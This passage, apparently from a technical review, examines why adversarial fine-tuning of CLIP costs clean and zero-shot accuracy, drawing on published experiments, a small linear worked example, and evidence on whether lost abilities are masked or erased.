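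Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP adversarially on 100,000 image-text pairs from the web, adding penalties that discourage the encoder from drifting. This model's average clean accuracy was 53.66%, a loss of more than eight points. Narrow data can hardly explain that loss, because fine-tuning on the same amount of web data without attacks did no harm on average. This is better evidence that the adversarial objective is to blame than the TinyImageNet comparison, in which the harm from narrow data had to be subtracted.

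However, the two web runs differed in more than the attacks. The clean run lasted ten epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate (which sets the size of each update) of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The paper's standard recipe for adversarial runs starts with twice that learning rate and gradually reduces it. Training stops only when robust accuracy on TinyImageNet has gone ten epochs without improving, so these runs last longer than ten epochs. Larger updates and longer training would both tend to make CLIP lose more, with or without attacks. The penalties had the opposite effect in a separate comparison with a million pairs, where they raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 55.84%. Without a clean run on the same schedule, we can't tell how these differences balance out.

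The same paper reports TeCoA with the full ImageNet training set as the proxy. Average clean accuracy was 51.35%, a loss of 10.7 points. To compare this with the TinyImageNet result, we need to use the same test datasets. The 14 datasets in the 2026 paper are the 16 from 2025 without ImageNet and PCAM, so the older averages can be recalculated from the published scores. The table shows how many points of clean accuracy each model lost, relative to the original CLIP in the same paper:

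| Fine-tuning data | Loss without attacks | Loss with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet with class labels | 5.7 | 22.3 |
| ImageNet with class labels | 1.6 (100,000 images) | 10.7 (about 1.28 million images) |
| Web images with their own captions | none (100,000 pairs) | 7.8 (1 million pairs, no penalties) |

In every row, most of the loss appears only when training includes attacks. But the loss in the right-hand column also shrinks a great deal as the data gets broader. Moving from TinyImageNet to web data reduces the loss by about 6 points without attacks and by more than 14 with them. The two causes don't simply add up, so there is no good way to say what percentage of the damage comes from each. Attacks force the encoder to change more, and narrow data leaves more of its abilities unprotected while it changes.

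The comparison between the first row and the others is rough, because the two papers trained their models differently. The lower two figures in the right-hand column are easier to compare because they come from the same paper. Replacing ImageNet with web pairs reduced the loss by 2.9 points, or by 1.6 points when Xing and colleagues added the same penalties to both methods. So at the scale of a million images, the choice between labelled ImageNet and web captions matters less than whether training includes attacks. TinyImageNet seems to be an unusually damaging proxy, and headline figures based on it exaggerate what a careful developer would lose. On the ImageNet figures, TeCoA would break even when attackers had altered about 26% of the images, compared with 47% on the TinyImageNet figures.

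Web data changes both the pictures and the training objective, but in one further run Xing and colleagues changed only the objective. They kept ImageNet and its class captions and replaced TeCoA's loss with the contrastive loss from CLIP's pre-training, still training against attacks. Clean accuracy barely changed, going from 51.35% to 51.66%. This suggests that varied pictures and captions help more than the form of the loss. The test is imperfect because a batch often contains several pictures of the same class, and the contrastive loss treats the caption of one as wrong for the others even when the captions are identical.

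### Familiar classes in unfamiliar pictures

A model can lose accuracy on food or aircraft because its fine-tuning data had little to do with them, but a loss on classes that the data did cover is harder to explain. Several datasets use ImageNet's class names but contain different kinds of pictures. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. ObjectNet shows objects at odd angles, in unusual positions and against unexpected backgrounds, and 113 of its 313 classes are also in ImageNet.

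Xing and colleagues tested two adversarially fine-tuned models on these collections. One was PMG-AFT, a version of TeCoA that uses the original CLIP as a guide, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The other was AdvFLYP with penalties, fine-tuned on a million web pairs. Clean accuracy was:

| Test data | Original CLIP | PMG-AFT (ImageNet) | AdvFLYP with penalties (web data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.8% | 61.7% | 52.4% |
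| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 65.1% | 59.9% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.5% | 36.9% | 37.1% |
| ObjectNet | 33.3% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.7% | 12.3% | 13.3% |

PMG-AFT gained two points of accuracy on ImageNet but lost more than half of its accuracy on ImageNet-A and about a third on ObjectNet. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed these losses. ImageNet-A uses 200 of the classes that PMG-AFT had just been trained on, so the class names were not new to the model, but it got worse at recognising the objects in difficult pictures.

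The AdvFLYP model in the last column was fine-tuned on varied web pictures instead of ImageNet, yet its losses on the four variants are nearly the same as PMG-AFT's. If ImageNet's narrowness had caused PMG-AFT's collapse on ImageNet-A, the web pictures should have prevented most of it, but they reduced the loss by only one point. The more likely cause is something both runs shared, and the attacks are the obvious candidate. The comparison isn't conclusive, because both runs also used similar penalties and updated the same encoder, and the table has no model fine-tuned without attacks.

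Other work shows why that missing control matters. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* presents a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB, which involves no attacks at all. ("Robustness" in the title means accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.) The benchmark uses eight variants of ImageNet, including ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. The procedure is to fine-tune a model on one variant, measure how its accuracy changes on the other seven, and repeat with each variant in turn. For a model fine-tuned on variant i, the score is

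RIᵢ = (1/7) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (accuracy on j after fine-tuning − accuracy on j before)

For a model pre-trained only on ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning on one variant raised accuracy on the others by 1.3 points on average. The result depended on the variant used, with a gain of 5.9 points from artificially corrupted pictures and a loss of 4.0 from ImageNet-A. Models pre-trained in CLIP's way on very large web collections did much worse. They began with the highest accuracy on most of the variants, but after fine-tuning on small datasets they could end up below models with far less pre-training. This collapse occurred in OpenAI's CLIP and in models pre-trained on 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, but not in those pre-trained on 100 million. It did not occur in the study's supervised models, which learned from labelled images.

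So ordinary fine-tuning can badly damage a CLIP model without attacks, although attacks made the forgetting worse in the direct comparisons. The losses in the controls above were modest, but they came from particular datasets and learning rates, and losses can be larger with others. Some of the ImageNet-RIB datasets are very small (ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures), and most of the models had already been fine-tuned once on ImageNet. An earlier abstract from the same project, *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, reports that the distance between the pre-training data and the fine-tuning data predicts how much accuracy a model loses on its pre-training dataset.

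### Adversarial images without the usual labels

In adversarial fine-tuning, "attacks" covers both showing the model altered images and requiring it to change its answers to them. An experiment in *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) suggests that requiring new answers does more of the damage. The paper is about machine unlearning, in which a developer tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples.

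They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and picked a random tenth of its training images for it to unlearn. For each one, they searched for a slightly altered version that the model got wrong, starting with a small limit on the change and doubling it until the attack succeeded. They then fine-tuned the model on these altered images, labelling each with the model's wrong answer, such as "dog" for an altered cat that it had mistaken for a dog.

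When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on mislabelled, altered versions of chosen images, its accuracy on ordinary test images barely fell if the original training data was also available. It was 93.5%, compared with 94.3% for a model trained from scratch without the chosen images. Accuracy was 91.7% when fine-tuning used only the chosen images and their altered versions, and the model stayed fairly accurate even when fine-tuned on only the altered images.

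The result depended on both the alterations and the labels. Accuracy fell much further when the altered images had some other wrong label. It also fell further when images with random alterations of the same size, or no alterations, kept the label that the attack had produced. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argue that because the model already classified the altered cat as a dog, fine-tuning on that pair only made it more confident and required little other change to the weights, whereas the other combinations contradicted what it had learned.

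TeCoA also contradicts the model, because it labels the altered cat "cat" and so requires the encoder to reverse its answer on images very close to the training images. On this view, the damage comes from how much the encoder has to change to get adversarial images right, not from the images themselves. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment had no run with correctly labelled adversarial images, which would have been the equivalent of TeCoA. The test images also came from the same ten classes as the training images, so the experiment is weak evidence about broad knowledge, and training a model to repeat its mistakes does not make it robust.

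One result on CLIP supports the same conclusion. FARE uses adversarial images without class labels, training the encoder to keep an altered image's embedding close to that of the original image. When Xing, Zhao and Sebe used it to fine-tune CLIP on TinyImageNet at 1/255, average clean accuracy fell 10.5 points to 51.02%, compared with a drop of 21.3 points for TeCoA. Average robust accuracy was also lower with FARE, at 20.00% against TeCoA's 26.54%, so FARE kept more of CLIP's abilities partly because it added less robustness.

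## What changes inside the model?

A classifier with three weights shows how adversarial fine-tuning can destroy an ability that ordinary fine-tuning on the same data would preserve.

### An example with three weights

The classifier multiplies three features of an input x by three weights, adds up the results to get the score w·x, and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction matches the true label y. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε does the most harm by moving every feature the full distance in whichever direction lowers the margin. This takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin for each feature, which leaves a worst-case margin of

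y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The formula goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which applied it to a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on attacked ones.

Suppose pre-training produced the weights (1, 1, 1), ε is 0.1, and every fine-tuning example has the feature values y·(1, 0.05, 0). The first feature is strong, the second is faint, and the third is unused. If the fine-tuning pictures are all of animals, the unused feature might be the shape of an aircraft's tail. The clean margin is 1.05, and the attacker can reduce it by 0.3, so the worst-case margin is 0.75. Setting the weights on the faint and unused features to zero lowers the clean margin to 1 but raises the worst-case margin to 0.90.

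Gradient descent on the usual logistic loss pushes the weights in these proportions:

| Feature | Value in the data, times y | Push from clean training | Push from training against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Faint | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Unused | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The faint feature adds 0.05 to the margin, but an attacker can use it to subtract 0.1. A classifier is therefore more robust without it, even though the feature helps when there is no attack.

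Losing the unused feature, by contrast, is avoidable forgetting. Suppose a second task has inputs y·(0, 0, 1). The original weights classify them with a worst-case margin of 0.7, but the weights (1, 0, 0) give every input a score of zero, so the classifier can only guess. The two tasks do not conflict, since the weights (1, 0, 1) have a worst-case margin of 0.8 on both. Clean fine-tuning would not have caused this loss, because it gives the unused weight no gradient. Adversarial training shrinks that weight twice as fast as the faint feature's weight, because the unused feature contributes nothing to offset the attacker's changes to it. Each example from the second task would push the weight back up by 0.9, which fits CLIP's smaller losses when the fine-tuning data came from the web.

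The example treats features as fixed, but CLIP's layers compute their own features, and each weight contributes to many of them. Clean fine-tuning can therefore damage CLIP's other abilities, as it did on TinyImageNet. The example also lets the attacker move every feature equally far. Real attackers change pixels, and an encoder might make the shape of a tail so hard to alter that suppressing it would barely improve robustness. A deep network's loss also has poor local minima in which training could get stuck, unlike the logistic loss of a linear classifier.

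### Which parts of CLIP change

CLIP's weights drifted further in adversarial than in ordinary fine-tuning when Wang and colleagues measured their relative distance from the original weights, θ₀:

‖θ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖

The three-weight example shows why this distance is a poor measure of harm. Raising the strong weight from 1 to 2 moves the weights the same distance as lowering the unused weight from 1 to 0, but only the second change destroys an ability.

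Comparing what the layers compute is more informative. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does this by feeding the same images to two models. At a chosen layer of each model, it tabulates how similar every image's internal representation is to every other's. If K and L are the two tables and H is a matrix that subtracts averages, then

CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH))

A score of 1 means the two layers arrange the images in the same pattern. Rotating all the representations together doesn't change the score, so a low score means the images' positions relative to one another have changed.

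Two studies used CKA to compare adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models with the original, and they disagree about where the change is greatest. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) found that similarity falls most sharply in the middle of the encoder, in blocks 4 to 8, and that the fall is largest for TeCoA with the bigger perturbation budget. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found the clearest change in the first block, which in their TeCoA and FARE models resembled no layer of the original. The original's first block was most similar to roughly the third to sixth blocks of the fine-tuned models, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the detection of edges and textures deeper into the network.

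Nie and colleagues then examined the earliest parts of the FARE model. Its first layer, which converts patches of pixels into numbers, had become more responsive to broad shapes and less responsive to patterns that vary rapidly from pixel to pixel. Its first attention block, which combines information from different patches, now produced nearly the same output whatever the picture. They compared this block's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.95, up from 0.37 in the original CLIP. Information about the picture still reaches later layers because each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it.

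Nie and colleagues replaced the original CLIP's modules one by one, starting from the input end, with modules from a FARE model fine-tuned on ImageNet, to find out what each part contributes. On ImageNet, replacing the early modules raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. On Flowers102, which the fine-tuning data did not cover, both clean and robust accuracy gradually declined as they replaced deeper modules. They conclude that the early layers provide most of the robustness, and that changes to the deeper layers mostly fit the model to ImageNet and make it worse at other tasks. In terms of the three-weight example, the loss of accuracy that robustness requires would occur in the early layers, and the avoidable forgetting would occur in the deeper layers.

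The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is shaky. In the same paper, a TeCoA model scores 49.6% on clean images, 48.7% under PGD at 1/255 and 48.4% at 4/255. Robust accuracy normally falls steeply as the budget grows, as it did for the TeCoA models that Xing, Zhao and Sebe tested. A result this flat often means the attacks are failing, and if so, the claim that robustness comes from the early layers could be wrong. The drop in clean accuracy on Flowers102 is more trustworthy because it involves no attack. But a network assembled from two models can do badly just because its halves were not trained together.

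Both studies look only at the image encoder. Xing and colleagues also tried AdvFLYP with the text encoder unfrozen, and performance dropped significantly. They suspect that training distorted the text encoder needlessly, since the attacks alter only images.

### Is lower sensitivity damage?

The most dramatic measured change is that τ, the measure of sensitivity to faint random noise used by Xing, Zhao and Sebe, fell by orders of magnitude. For small noise n,

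τ ≈ ‖J(x)·n‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where J(x) lists how fast each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value.

Random noise is a much gentler test than an attack. In a linear score with d inputs and weights of equal size, an attack within ε shifts the score √(3d) times as far as random noise typically does, because random changes mostly cancel out. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for CLIP, the factor is 672. This is how the original CLIP can be robust to random noise and still fail under attack. Because random noise points in no special direction, such a large fall in τ means that the encoder became less responsive in almost every direction, unless a few directions had accounted for nearly all of its response.

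Lower sensitivity could both make the model robust and reduce its expressive power, as Xing, Zhao and Sebe believe. The idea that these two effects go together is older than CLIP. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to attack. According to the curve fitted to its results, the alteration needed to fool a classifier shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The suggested reason is that a classifier has to respond to small differences to tell similar breeds of dog apart, and an attacker can imitate those differences.

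The comparison between fine-tuning methods fits this account. FARE kept more clean accuracy than TeCoA but gained less robustness, and it also kept more of CLIP's sensitivity. But losing sensitivity does not always seem to make a model more robust. When Xing, Zhao and Sebe fine-tuned a copy of CLIP without attacks, it lost some sensitivity and some clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy barely moved, from 2.70% to 2.91%.

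An experiment by Nie and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much accuracy depends on fine detail. They left CLIP's weights unchanged and used a filter to blur away the most rapidly varying patterns in each picture before passing it to the model. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points on Caltech256 (everyday objects), 1.9 on SUN397 (scenes), 2.8 on EuroSAT and 5.0 on Food101. In the same paper, TeCoA lost 19.0 points on SUN397, ten times as much as the filter, so most of its loss there probably does not come from giving up the finest detail. The filter is mild, though, and a robust model may have to give up more detail than it removes. These results suggest to me that robustness does require lower sensitivity, but that the measured reduction also includes a good deal of damage that robustness does not require.

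### How clean fine-tuning distorts features

In the three-weight example, clean fine-tuning leaves the unused weight alone and does no harm. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that it can do harm once the model has a second layer. Their model computes features Bx from the input x, and a final layer, or head, v combines them into the prediction vᵀBx. With squared-error loss, the gradient for B is zero in every direction that the training inputs do not cover. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along the directions the inputs do cover, while the head, which is used for all directions, adjusts to the changed features.

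A small example shows the effect. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pre-training has produced a feature equal to x₁ + x₂. A new head multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. In the fine-tuning data, x₁ varies but x₂ is always 0. If we train only the head, v rises to 1 and the model is right on all inputs. If we train both layers in very small steps, v rises to only 0.79 and the feature becomes 1.27x₁ + x₂, so the model predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂. This is correct on the fine-tuning data but wrong whenever x₂ is not 0, even though the feature's weight on x₂ is still 1.

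Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, including CLIP. They compared full fine-tuning with training only a new head, using ten pairs of datasets in which the test pictures differed from the training pictures. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on familiar pictures (85% versus 83%) but lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones (59% versus 66%). To fix this, they trained the head first and then the whole network. Starting with a good head leaves less error to correct by changing the features, which changed 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary full fine-tuning. Accuracy on unfamiliar pictures was 10 points higher.

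More recent work confirms that standard fine-tuning can change CLIP's features drastically. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses a dictionary of features learned from the original CLIP to reconstruct each of the model's internal representations from a few entries. After standard fine-tuning, these reconstructions were less accurate than guessing zero for every value.

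Kumar and colleagues' theory only partly explains what happens to CLIP in adversarial fine-tuning. TeCoA uses frozen caption embeddings in place of a new head, and these are good from the start, which should limit the distortion. The theory also assumes that the training inputs leave some directions untouched, but an attack adds a small change along every direction the model responds to, including those in which the training data never varies. Training therefore actively reduces features outside the data's range, as it does the unused weight, instead of leaving them as they were while the rest of the model moves.

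*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) suggests that adversarial fine-tuning can waste good pre-trained features even on the task it trains for. The paper starts with an image model that was already robust from pre-training and trains it on Caltech256 against attacks of size 8/255. Training every weight gave lower accuracy (77.9% clean and 50.1% robust) than training only the head (86.7% clean and 52.2% robust). Training only the head would not make the original CLIP robust, because its pre-trained features are not robust.

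### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

By 2019, the standard explanation for why robustness and accuracy compete was that accurate classifiers rely on many faint features. Tsipras and colleagues had also observed that the features robust classifiers learn tend to match what people notice in a picture. In 2019, Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced TRADES, a training method with an explicit setting for how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. These researchers studied classifiers trained from scratch, so they left open what happens to robustness when training starts from a pre-trained model.

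In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked robustness during ordinary fine-tuning, without adversarial examples in the training data. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, in seven ways and tested it against 15-step PGD at 1/255 as often as every 50 updates. On Caltech256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around update 400, then fell to about 10%.

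Much of the early rise is probably automatic, because the model starts with a random head and has to learn to classify images at all before it can classify attacked ones. The later fall is more informative. Li and colleagues attribute it to the model learning faint but predictive features after it has used the sturdier ones. The three-weight example shows the same effect if it has enough faint features. In the units used above, each clean update raises the strong weight by 1 and every faint weight by 0.05, so with d faint features the worst-case margin changes by 0.9 − 0.0025d. With more than 360 faint features, clean training makes the classifier easier to attack even as its clean margin grows.

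The conflict between accuracy and robustness was mild on CIFAR-10, whose classes the model already knew from pre-training, and stronger on bird species and dog breeds, where classes differ in small details. We would expect this if fine distinctions depend on faint features. Training every weight gave a worse balance between accuracy and robustness than several methods that added or changed only a few weights. In separate tests on unfamiliar styles of picture, such as sketches, Li and colleagues found no such conflict. Accuracy on those pictures rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off.

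### When attacks stop a model from learning

Adversarial fine-tuning can also lower clean accuracy by interfering with how the model learns the new task. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues call this "suboptimal transfer". They gave pre-trained models a new head and trained all the weights on one of five datasets for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy rose from the first epoch when they trained without attacks, but with attacks of 4/255, validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, until about epoch 25 on car models and until after epoch 30 on aircraft. Models that were delayed longer ended up worse, with a correlation above 90%. Even attacks of 1/255 could lower clean accuracy by up to 14 points.

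Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, changes the strength of the attacks over time. If ε is the target budget, the budget at epoch t is α(t)·ε, where

α(t) = 0 for t < T₁; (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂; and 1 for t ≥ T₂

They set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37. The model trains on clean images for the first quarter of the run, faces steadily stronger attacks for the next half, and trains at full strength for the last quarter. These are the results for a CLIP vision transformer with a target of 4/255:

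| Dataset | Full-strength attacks throughout: clean / robust | Epsilon-Scheduling: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft variants | 5.0% / 3.3% | 69.8% / 33.9% |
| Caltech256 | 31.9% / 15.5% | 74.8% / 46.6% |
| Car models | 4.9% / 3.0% | 86.7% / 58.6% |
| Bird species | 14.0% / 3.6% | 74.4% / 35.7% |
| Dog breeds | 7.9% / 3.3% | 63.2% / 20.9% |

The scheduled runs did better on both measures, so the other runs had low clean accuracy because they found a poor solution, not because robustness required it. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the clean and adversarial losses pull the weights in conflicting directions near the pre-trained starting point, and that learning the task first leads to a solution with a much lower clean loss and a similar adversarial loss. At 4/255, the schedule improved clean accuracy for all six pre-trained models on every dataset, though constant attacks gave higher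 robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were already robust from pre-training needed the schedule much less, and for them it usually raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness somewhat.

These experiments measured performance only on the new task, so they don't show whether the model forgot what it learned in pre-training. One variant comes closer to showing forgetting. Ngnawé and colleagues trained on clean images first, then switched straight to full-strength attacks. Validation accuracy fell to its starting value and recovered only if the switch came early. The sudden change of objective had erased what the model had learned about the new task. Increasing the attack strength gradually might also protect CLIP's older abilities, but the study did not test this, and the clean epochs at the start could themselves cause some forgetting.

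## Is the knowledge erased, or only harder to reach?

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy can fall after adversarial fine-tuning even if the image encoder has lost no information, because its embeddings may no longer match the frozen caption embeddings. Researchers often assume that knowledge has been lost. *LORE* (2025), for example, treats a steep fall in clean accuracy as a sign that the model may be losing "significant pretrained knowledge".

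Suppose pictures of pizza have a cosine of 0.25 with the caption "a photo of pizza" and 0.22 with "a photo of pie", while pictures of pie have 0.22 and 0.25. Fine-tuning then shifts every embedding in the same direction, which adds 0.04 to every picture's cosine with the pie caption. CLIP now labels every picture as pie, because even pizza pictures have a cosine of 0.26 with the pie caption and only 0.25 with the pizza caption. But the two kinds of picture are as distinct as before. The pizza cosine minus the pie cosine is −0.01 for pizzas and −0.07 for pies, so a threshold of −0.04 would classify every picture correctly. If fine-tuning had instead given both kinds of picture the same embedding, no rule could separate them.

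An ability is masked if the information survives but the model no longer uses it, and erased if the information is gone. Schlarmann and colleagues, who introduced FARE, proved that an image embedding that stays near its original position keeps nearly the same cosine similarity with every caption. So if fine-tuning has hardly moved an encoder's embeddings, it can't have masked or erased much. Embeddings that have moved far are consistent with either masking or erasure.

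### Probes, retraining and interpolation

The most direct test is to compare linear probes on the encoder before and after fine-tuning. A probe learns its own class boundaries, so its accuracy doesn't depend on where the caption embeddings lie. If zero-shot accuracy has dropped but probe accuracy has not, the ability is masked. If both have dropped, the embeddings have lost information, or at least no longer hold it in a form a linear classifier can use. Probes can also hide damage, because a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples may find a good boundary even in poor embeddings.

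Brief retraining tests how easily an ability comes back. A model that regains the ability within a few updates probably still had most of it. To be sure, we need to compare it with a model that never had the ability, which might learn just as fast. The evidence is stronger still if the retraining data leaves out the items in the final test.

Interpolation mixes the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

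θ(α) = αθ₀ + (1 − α)θ₁

This tests how easily the damage can be repaired. It can't show that the knowledge survived fine-tuning, because the original weights reintroduce the old knowledge. If some value of α restores most of a robust model's clean accuracy and keeps most of its robustness, then much of the damage was unnecessary for robustness, whether the knowledge was masked or erased.

### Ordinary fine-tuning does both kinds of damage

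Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, measured forgetting in CLIP with linear probes. They studied ordinary fine-tuning, with no adversarial images. For a dataset D that played no part in the fine-tuning, they define what they call concept forgetting by the change in probe accuracy:

Δ_LP(D) = (probe accuracy on D after fine-tuning) − (probe accuracy on D before)

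A negative value means forgetting. They fine-tuned CLIP in six ways on each of ten datasets. The standard way trains the image encoder together with a classification layer that starts out as the caption embeddings, so it resembles TeCoA without the attacks. After standard fine-tuning on EuroSAT's satellite images, accuracy on the other datasets changed by these numbers of points:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
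|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | −28.4 | −2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | −24.6 | −9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | −18.0 | −5.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | −14.2 | −5.1 |
| StanfordCars | −12.3 | −7.9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −7.8 | −1.3 |
| DTD (textures) | −7.1 | −5.9 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | −6.4 | −8.4 |
| Average | −14.9 | −5.7 |

Masking accounts for much of the zero-shot loss. On RESISC45, whose pictures are the most like EuroSAT's, a probe still reached 89.7%, so the encoder's features still separated aerial scenes almost as well as before, but they had moved away from the matching captions. The features also got worse, since the probe lost more accuracy on traffic signs than zero-shot classification did. We can't subtract one column from the other to get the masked share, because the probe learns from labelled examples and generally starts from a higher accuracy.

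Average accuracy can obscure larger losses on individual datasets. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on traffic signs, average probe accuracy fell by 5.9 points, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 19.8. Accuracy on house numbers rose by 16.8 points, presumably because many signs have digits on them. Probe accuracy also fell when DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, was fine-tuned on ImageNet. DINOv2 has no text encoder for its image features to become misaligned with, so the masking in the pizza example can't explain that loss.

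Their remedy, LDIFS, adds a penalty for changing the model's internal features:

loss = classification loss + λ · average of ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀(x)‖²

Here Φ(x) joins the features from five depths in the encoder being trained, and Φ₀(x) joins those from the original encoder. Penalising changes in the last layer alone was much less effective. The best version of LDIFS scored 98.2% on EuroSAT, against 98.8% for standard fine-tuning. It raised average probe accuracy on the other datasets by 1.3 points, whereas standard fine-tuning lowered it by 5.7. It also raised zero-shot accuracy, averaged from the published scores, by 2.1 points. Keeping the features close to the originals therefore also preserved their match with the captions, although the penalty used only EuroSAT images.

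Adversarial fine-tuning is a harder case, because some features have to change for the model to resist attacks. *LORE* reports that FARE had a poor trade-off between clean and robust accuracy when trained with a similar penalty on the final embeddings.

Interpolation also helped with ordinary fine-tuning, though unevenly. Mukhoti and colleagues chose α by accuracy on the fine-tuning task and measured forgetting on five other datasets. The average probe loss shrank from 5.6 points to 1.2 after fine-tuning on EuroSAT, but only from 11.0 to 7.2 after fine-tuning on house numbers. *On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a small amount of interpolation improved CLIP on both satellite images and ImageNet only after long fine-tuning on the satellite images.

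### Masked abilities in language models

The best evidence that fine-tuning can mask an ability without erasing it comes from language models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count how often a letter, almost always a, appears in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count b's. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could succeed by counting a's and adding one. The models got much worse at the original task, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability. Linear probes could usually still read the number of a's from the models' internal layers. Jain and colleagues call the small added change a "wrapper" around an intact ability. The result was weaker at the higher of their two learning rates, where some probes also lost accuracy.

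They also took models that wrote children's stories, fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists, and then trained them to include twists again. At the start of this retraining, one of these models and a control that had seen no twists in pre-training each included twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 updates, the fine-tuned model included them in 56% and the control in 31%. After 3,000 updates, the figures were 75% and 81%. The surviving ability was visible only in how quickly the model recovered, so a longer retraining test without a control would not have revealed it.

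Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ruled out relearning more cleanly in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. They then retrained the model on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% when they retrained the model only after fine-tuning had ended. The model could not have learned facts about the second half from questions about the first, so it must have kept the facts it seemed to have forgotten. Freezing the bottom layers during fine-tuning raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%, compared with at most 22% for the other methods they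 tried that also stored no old data.

Masking can even undo itself. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, and then on new people whose answers overlapped only with group B's. Recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly recovered although those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined for good. In a simplified model, they traced the collapse to a shift that all the old facts shared. If h is the internal representation of an old fact, then at first

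rate of change of h ≈ −α · (average error signal from the new facts)

where α is now the share of structure that all the facts have in common. Every old fact moves the same way, as in the pizza example, and the facts stay distinct from one another. Once the model has learned the new facts, its normalisation layer, which fixes the length of each representation, causes further training to reverse the shift. Smaller changes to individual facts keep building up, and these cause the lasting loss. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse. Palit and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kotha and colleagues, who found that a different prompt can bring back abilities a language model seems to have lost.

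There are two reasons to expect less masking in adversarially fine-tuned CLIP. First, in the experiment by Palit and colleagues, the answers to the new facts displaced group A's answers. In a zero-shot test on Food101, the only possible answers are 101 dishes, so a shift towards TinyImageNet's captions can't make CLIP answer "goldfish" and can lower accuracy only by favouring some dishes over others. Second, training against attacks, unlike ordinary training, erased the unused feature in the three-weight example. CLIP is far more complicated than that example, so this result is a reason to run the tests on robust encoders, not a prediction of what they would find.

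### Evidence from adversarially fine-tuned encoders

Such tests are much scarcer for robust encoders. The closest is by Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, and the model is not CLIP but DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They hardened DINO on ImageNet with a method called DeACL, which pulls the embeddings of attacked images towards those of clean ones and keeps the clean ones close to the original model's. They then froze the encoder and trained a new linear layer for each task:

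| Task | Measure | Original DINO | After DeACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | accuracy | 98% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 94% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | accuracy | 76% | 72% |
| PASCAL VOC (outlining objects) | overlap with the true outlines | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| CityScapes (outlining parts of street scenes) | overlap with the true outlines | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| NYU-Depth (judging distances) | error, so lower is better | 0.61 | 0.68 |

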